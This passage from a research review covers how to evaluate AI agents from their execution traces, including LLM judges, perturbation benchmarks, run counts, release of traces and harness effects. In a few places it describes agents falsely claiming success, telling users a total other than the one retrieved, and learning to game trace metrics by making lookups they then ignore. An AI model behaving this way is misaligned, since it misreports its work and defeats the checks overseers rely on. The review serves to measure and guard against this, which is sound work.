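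This undercounting changed a ranking. On the WebArena benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o under the rules (29.5% to 25.6%) but lower when experts judged the results (33.3% to 42.3%).

The twelve judges in the study were too generous instead. At least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts. One judge praised an agent for buying a box of cereal that it had only put in the cart. The judges were even worse at questions about the agent's path. One based on GPT-4o mini was right only about 7% of the time when it warned of harmful side effects. The judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better, but the rules would still reject the full sentence about Acadia.

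### Cheaper ways to read long traces

Having a judge examine every step separately is slow and expensive. Phan and colleagues designed LiteTrajEval to need only one judge call per trace:

1. In advance, a language model studies earlier tool outputs from the same kind of work and writes rules for recognising errors and warnings.
2. A program applies these rules to each new trace and marks suspicious steps.
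3. The program shortens the trace to 50,000 characters. It removes repeated text first and keeps more of the suspicious steps than of the others.
4. One judge reads the result and names the steps where the run went wrong, with reasons.

On 73 failed runs, LiteTrajEval cost $0.42 in total and took about 31 minutes. AgentRx, which makes several calls per trace with the same model, cost $2.46 and took nearly four and a half hours. Among the Magentic-One runs where each method reported a problem, LiteTrajEval also came within three steps of 83% of the failures that people had marked, compared with 45% for AgentRx.

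The judge call was essential, because the rules alone found a problem in only 57% of the Magentic-One runs and 31% of the shop runs. Adding GPT-5-mini as the judge raised these figures to 98% and 90%. But every run in the test had failed, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The results are good evidence that LiteTrajEval can locate a known failure cheaply, but the test didn't measure how often it would flag a sound run. Shortening a trace can also remove the one fact that matters, as happened with the safeguards in Im's study.

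A simple text classifier can check runs even faster. Advani's took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. When each method could send 10% of runs to a human reviewer, the classifier found 72% of the false claims of success and the best judge found 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, and its AUROC fell from about 0.83 to 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse. It is useful for deciding which runs people should read first, but it can't replace human reviewers.

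Other researchers accept a higher cost to catch more errors. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the work among specialised judges, each checking one thing, such as whether the agent followed its plan or called its tools correctly. Together, the judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked in GAIA traces, while a single general judge found at most 154. Using more judges also creates more chances to flag correct steps as errors, and these figures don't count such false alarms.

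In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) give the judge a running list of each tool call, its input and its result, and ask it whether each of the agent's statements follows from that list. The judge needs no reference path, so it doesn't penalise unusual routes. On traces with planted flaws, the list raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy at spotting unnecessary steps from 86% to 95%, and a small Llama model's from 56% to 70%.

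### Combining rules, judges and people

These results suggest a procedure that gives each reader the work it does best:

1. **Use rules for whatever the trace can establish exactly.** Examples are whether a required lookup came before a write, whether a call failed and how many tokens the run used. Each rule should be able to return "can't tell", and should cite the event that supports its label.
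2. **Use a judge for questions of meaning.** Ask it narrow questions, such as whether each statement to the customer matches a tool result, and give it the evidence it needs to answer them.
3. **Calibrate the judge on pairs of clean and faulty runs.** Keep it only if it flags the faulty versions much more often. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the instructions or the software that runs the model. In Mohammadi's study, a newer version of that software changed the share of faults flagged by up to 54 percentage points, with the same model and instructions.
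4. **Have two people label a sample of runs without seeing the other verdicts.** Include runs that the rules and the judge passed, and check how often the two people agree.

False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty. Mohammadi's judge that read only the reply caught 61% of faults and flagged 33% of clean runs, so it would flag about 31 faulty runs and 314 clean ones. Only 9% of its warnings would be right. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, it would flag about 43 faulty runs and 34 clean ones, and 55% of its warnings would be right.

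The human sample also has to be designed for rare faults. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 runs, and people label 50 of the flagged runs and 50 of the 900 others. Each labelled run then stands for 2 runs in the flagged group and 18 in the unflagged group. If the labellers find 25 faulty runs in the flagged group and one in the unflagged group, the estimate is 50 + 18 = 68 faulty runs, of which the judge caught 74%. A second faulty run in the unflagged group would raise the estimate to 86 and lower the share caught to 58%. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go to the runs the judge passed.

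## How would a benchmark that reports traces be built?

A benchmark that reports traces needs tasks and perturbations that bring out different kinds of failure, and enough repeated runs to tell those failures from chance. Its designers also have to decide how to present the results and how much of each trace to publish. Several benchmarks from 2026 include parts of this design.

### Choosing tasks

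Designers of ordinary benchmarks mostly want tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones. For *ClawProBench*, Xiao (2026) tried candidate tasks on six models, kept mainly those the models disagreed on, and revised or dropped those that were too easy.

An easy task can be more useful than a hard one for studying perturbations. If an agent solves a task in every clean run, a failure after a perturbation probably comes from the perturbation. A task the agent never solves can't reveal this effect, because the agent fails even without the perturbation. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model, so those tasks can't show whether an agent recovers from a perturbation.

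Each task also needs room for the failure it is meant to reveal:

- **Silent corruption** requires an answer that depends on a value a tool could return wrongly without an error message. A second source for that value gives the agent a chance to notice.
- **Detours** require more than one workable route and a step limit generous enough to allow them.
- **Early stops** require several separate things to finish, so that an agent can do the first and leave the rest.

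*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) chooses tasks by type of failure. Its agents work at a command line, in an environment that already contains unfinished, outdated or conflicting items. In one task, the planned next step for a release is out of date. The agent has to retire that step, create the right one and add a calendar event. It fails if it does only some of these.

No model completed tasks of this type more than about 17% of the time, but all seven avoided creating duplicates in at least 95% of the tasks that tested for them. Success at resuming an interrupted job ranged from 17% to 90%, depending largely on whether the agent looked at the existing items before acting. The models' overall scores ranged only from 36% to 45%, so they barely reflected these differences.

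Designers should also check the answer key before perturbing anything. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. A wrong key would make some successful recoveries look like failures.

### Choosing perturbations

A perturbation should leave the task solvable and its correct answer known. It should also change something the agent actually reads. Here is one possible set of six for a task like the fast-food spreadsheet:

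| What changes | Example | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Reword the question but keep its meaning | An answer that depends on the wording |
| Written instructions | Add a procedure for an unrelated task | A detour |
| Notes from earlier work | Delete a figure that is still in the file | A guess or an early stop |
| A tool's description | Give a parameter the wrong name | Repeated failed calls |
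| A tool's result | Return one wrong figure, on the first reading only | Silent corruption |
| A tool's availability | Make the first call time out | An early stop or a duplicated action |

The first four rows follow AgentPerturb, the test by Xu and colleagues. They changed each of these four sources of information in three ways, by removing something, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error, which gives 12 kinds of perturbation. A language model wrote each change, and a second model checked that only one source had changed, the goal was the same and at least one route to the answer remained. If the missing information was essential, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

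One task asks how much value an acquisition adds. The agent should subtract one valuation multiple, 4.5, from another, 17.1, and multiply the difference by the target company's earnings of $466 million, which gives $5,871.6 million. The perturbation deleted the 17.1 from the agent's notes but left it in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, multiplied 4.5 by 466, and reported $2,097 million. Because the correct answer hadn't changed, the benchmark's usual grader could mark this wrong.

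AgentPerturb doesn't alter the results that tools return during a run, so a trace benchmark would have to add the last two rows of the table. It should also script its faults so that the same call fails in every perturbed run. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates 30 tools that fail at random, with a base success rate of 80%. At that rate, if a task needs five calls, about a third of runs will have no fault (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), while others will have several. Random faults are realistic, but they make it unclear whether a difference between two traces comes from the agent's behaviour or from which calls happened to fail.

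### What existing suites found

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, perturbations lowered the average score from 70.3 to 55.0, a relative loss of 21.8%. On Toolathlon, which covers work across many software applications, they lowered it from 25.0 to 18.4, a relative loss of 26.4%. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean APEX-Agents tasks, but with perturbations Hunyuan-3-High fell to 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max to 36.4.

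The researchers conclude that where noise enters matters more than its type. They measured how strongly pairs of perturbations correlated in which tasks they hurt. The average correlation was 0.45 for pairs that changed the same source, 0.37 for pairs that shared only a type (such as missing information), and 0.39 for pairs that shared neither. These differences are small, and each model ran each version of a task only once. The result reasonably supports covering every source of information, but it is too weak to justify leaving out a type of noise.

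The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. With Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description cut success by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one cut it by about 5. There were only about 20 changes of each kind, but the result makes sense because a missing tool is obvious, while a misleading description produces no error.

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared two groups of rewrites that leave a question's correct answer unchanged. The first group changed the words that carry the meaning, through paraphrase or synonyms, and the second changed only the presentation, through reordering, reformatting or an irrelevant extra sentence. The study matched the rewrites by how much text they altered. Across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design, the first group changed the agent's answer 19.69 percentage points more often than the second.

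The direction of this result is plausible. Rabanser and colleagues also found that most models coped well with tool faults and altered interfaces but varied widely in their sensitivity to rewording. The size is much less certain:

- A small model with 3 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases, and a related model checked them. Some may have changed the question, which a program that only reformats text is less likely to do.
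- Without the Qwen models, the gap was 11.10 points.
- When a different model judged a sample of the decisions again, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations.
- On a new model that Zhang and Guo had kept out of the main analysis, the gap was about 1 point even on the tasks where they expected it to be clearest.

A trace benchmark should therefore include rewordings, but people should check that each one still asks the same question.

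ResiliBench tests how agents handle flawed instructions. Its 5,040 tasks come with different prompts, including a good plan and a plan with errors such as missing or misordered steps. Average success was 62.1% with good plans and 54.3% with flawed ones, but the drop varied widely between models. Ao and colleagues report in their slides that GPT-4o-mini fell only from 67.7% to 62.2%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 60.1% to 20.0%. With no plan, average success was 51.4%, so a flawed plan was still slightly better than none on average. An agent earns the top grade only if it runs the tools in the proper sequence, so one that ignored a bad plan and found its own route could lose marks.

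### How many runs does it take?

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, with five clean runs of each and five runs under each of six perturbations. Each agent then needs

50 × (5 + 6 × 5) = 1,750 runs,

compared with 50 for a single attempt at each task. Claude Opus 4's run on GAIA cost about $4 per question, so at that price the full design would cost about $7,000 per agent instead of $200.

The amount of computing required already limits research. Xu and colleagues used only 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks because the others didn't complete the clean run and all 12 perturbations within the computing budget, even with only one run per condition.

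There are several ways to save runs:

- **Do the clean runs first.** If the agent reliably solves only 35 of the 50 tasks, perturbing just those takes the total to 1,300. Comparisons between agents then have to use the tasks that all of them solve.
- **Rotate the perturbations.** Giving each task three of the six takes 1,000 runs, and each perturbation still appears in 25 tasks.
- **Repeat selectively.** Running every perturbation once takes 550 runs, including the clean ones. Four more runs for a third of the 300 task–perturbation pairs bring the total to 950.

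The designers can miss unreliable agents if they repeat only the failures. An agent that recovers 55% of the time has a 55% chance of passing its first run, and the task would then not be repeated. The extra runs should therefore include repeats of a random sample of passes.

Clean repeats are the worst runs to cut, because they supply the noise floor for every perturbation. Repeats under perturbation are easier to cut if the aim is only an average, because spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks usually gives a more precise average than repeating the same tasks. Repeats are necessary for finding out whether an agent handles a particular task reliably, and five are too few to be sure. Using the earlier decision rule's 20 runs per condition would bring the total to 7,000.

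Even 1,750 runs leave a fairly wide margin of error. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of its 250 clean runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin would be about 6 points either way. If the agent always passed or always failed each task, the repeats would add no information about other tasks, and the margin for 50 tasks would be about 13 points. The actual margin is somewhere between these, so a gap of a few points between two agents is weak evidence that one is better.

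Testing perturbations in combination would take far more runs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) considers repeated runs, reworded requests and tool faults together, because their effects may interact. Testing all 15 pairs of the six perturbations, with five runs each, would add 3,750 runs. A benchmark could instead test a few pairs of perturbations that are likely to occur together, such as a renamed parameter and an outdated instruction that still uses the old name.

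### What the results table would show

The table below shows a possible set of results for two invented agents:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint success | Share of clean runs that end correctly | 90% | 80% |
| Outcome stability | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the task's pass rate in clean runs | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Divergence above the noise floor | Share of perturbed runs above the noise cut-off | 60% | 35% |
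| Recovery | Share of perturbed runs that end correctly, on tasks solved in at least four of five clean runs | 90% | 80% |
| Cost | Median token ratio, with the 90th percentile in brackets | 1.2 (1.6) | 1.3 (4.0) |
| Rule breaches | Share of all runs that break a binding rule | 30% | 0% |

The stability formula comes from Rabanser and colleagues. It gives 1 if an agent always passes or always fails a task, 0 if it passes half the time, and 0.36 if it passes four times in five. An agent that fails everything is perfectly stable by this measure, so it is useful only alongside the success rate. A benchmark needs two cost figures because a few very expensive runs can leave the median unchanged.

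Combining the rows into one score would hide differences between the agents. If a leaderboard averaged success, stability, recovery and the share of runs without a breach, both agents would get 0.85, even though P breaks a rule in almost a third of its runs and Q never does. Endpoint scores have the same problem. Divergence couldn't go into the average at all, because a high value isn't consistently good or bad.

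Rabanser and colleagues publish an overall score but leave safety out of it. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%, which an average would hide. They treat safety as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset.

A combined score also depends on its weights. ClawProBench weights correctness at 65% and process at 35% in each run's score. When Xiao changed the split to 50–50, at least one of 39 entries moved 14 places. A leaderboard can still let readers sort by whichever row matters to them. For example, a company that handles payments might first exclude every agent with a breach.

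### Giving credit for the path without prescribing it

ClawProBench and DynamicMCPBench both use the trace in their scores, but in different ways. Xiao scores each run with this formula:

score = G × (0.65C + 0.35P) × (1 − E)

C is the share of correctness points earned and P is the process score, both from 0 to 1. G reduces the score after a safety violation, and E is a penalty for using more tool calls than the estimated number needed.

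A run with the right result and no process credit gets 0.65, if the other two terms don't reduce it. Disagreement about the process can therefore lower the score by at most 0.35. In one scheduling task, any optimal schedule earns full credit for correctness, and the process score depends on whether the trace shows the agent reading the necessary inputs and writing the result. The agent can read the inputs in any order. Order affects the score only when the task tests it, for example when the agent must get approval before acting.

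This is a sensible way to allow different routes, but it can still penalise adaptive behaviour. An agent that makes an extra call to check a suspicious figure may lose points for both redundancy and efficiency, even though that call may be the right response to a perturbation. A trace benchmark would do better to report cost separately, as in the table above.

Kamiński and colleagues score required effects instead. An agent first completes a goal using live online tools. A language model then turns its trace into a list of things any solution must do, such as calling one of several interchangeable tools or obtaining a certain value. The list can also include forbidden actions. A program checks each new run against the list and never grades the final answer. They chose this method because a reference answer goes out of date when it depends on live data. Human reviewers later found only 79%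 of the reference answers fully correct, which supported the choice.

The benchmark replays recorded tool results so that every model gets the same conditions. This is an advantage because when the researchers repeated old calls on the live services, only 33% of the calls that completed gave identical results. But an agent gets an error if it makes a call with no close match in the recording, so a valid route fails if the first agent never tried it.

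Human reviewers of one model's results agreed with 95% of the passes but only 74% of all verdicts. The model passed 48.5% of the tasks, so if the reviewed verdicts had the same pass rate, the reviewers disagreed with nearly half of the failures. Some of these disagreements may come from faulty tasks rather than unusual routes, but Kamiński and colleagues are right to call their scores lower bounds.

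A frozen copy of the environment with working tools would therefore suit perturbation tests better than replay. The benchmark should also grade the answer, because an agent graded only on effects could retrieve the right total, tell the user a different one, and pass.

### Publishing traces without leaking answers or personal data

Developers can train the next model on a benchmark's published traces, which usually contain the answers. The designers could publish full traces for some tasks and withhold the others until those tasks are retired. Xiao recommends releasing tasks in stages and labelling entries from developers who had already seen them. Designers can also use task templates, as Lai and colleagues do, and fill them with different places, people and dates so that a memorised answer won't fit the next version.

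The easiest way to protect personal data is to use none, and many benchmarks already use invented customers. Protecting it is harder in traces of real work. *CatchBench* (2026) uses public records, some of which had contact details in their descriptions. It removed those descriptions, then scanned the 1,187 released records for seven patterns, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and found no matches.

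A trace can still identify someone even if a scan finds no personal data in it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested 15 ways of preparing traces for release, using 240 runs with invented customers. Deleting text that matched common patterns still let an attacker single out the customer in 225 runs, partly because encoded email addresses remained. The deletions also removed evidence that engineers need. A diagnostic program produced correct output for all 210 runs with a planted fault when it used the original traces, but for only 140 when it used the redacted ones.

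Replacing each customer's details with a consistent pseudonym within each run worked much better. The program again succeeded in all 210 runs, and the attacker's search for identifiers singled out no customers. The pseudonym system was written for the same formats that the attacker searched, so it might do worse on others. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify 97 of the 240 customers from the row counts. Publishers would have to check for identifying numbers as well as identifying text.

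Companies may also want to protect their methods. In *RedAct*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) gave some agents private instructions for specialised tasks, then tested whether other agents could learn the same skills from the published traces. The other agents gained 45% to 67% of the benefit that the instructions provided, depending on how they used the traces. The benefit disappeared after a language model rewrote the traces to hide formulas, thresholds and similar details.

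Rewriting a trace preserves much of the evidence for an audit, but someone checking a calculation may need a formula that the rewriting hides. RedAct can also insert harmless extra actions as a watermark, which a trace comparison would count as divergence. A benchmark should therefore calculate its results from the original traces and give auditors access to them, even if the public sees only an edited version.

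### Results that depend on the harness

Another objection is that traces depend as much on the harness as on the model. Xiao ran four models on the same 68 tasks in three harnesses, with three attempts at each task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three attempts on 24 tasks in one harness and 11 in another, while Kimi-K2.6 did so on 28 tasks in all three. No harness was best for every model. Across four releases of a single harness, the number of tasks DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed on all three attempts ranged from 15 to 25. Xiao ran only one set of three attempts for each combination, so some of these differences could be chance.

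Endpoint scores, which count passes, have the same problem. A practical solution is to rank combinations of model and harness and publish the exact version of each. Comparing an agent's perturbed runs with its own clean runs also removes some of the harness's influence on divergence, because a planning step that the harness always adds, for example, appears in both. To make claims about the model alone, researchers would have to test it in several harnesses.

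### Training agents to produce tidy traces

A metric may stop measuring what it was designed for once developers train agents to do well on it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security, though they don't report observing this.

An agent could learn to make a required lookup and ignore the result. One way to detect this is to write two versions of a task in which the lookup returns different results that call for different actions. For the airline's 24-hour cancellation rule, the customer could say the same thing in both versions but have booked that morning in one and a week earlier in the other. An agent that ignores the lookup will treat both bookings alike, when it should cancel only the first.

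Designers can also keep some perturbations secret and change them regularly, so that an agent can't learn a fixed response to each. They should leave divergence out of the training reward. An agent can most easily keep divergence low by carrying on as if nothing had changed, so rewarding low divergence would encourage silent corruption.
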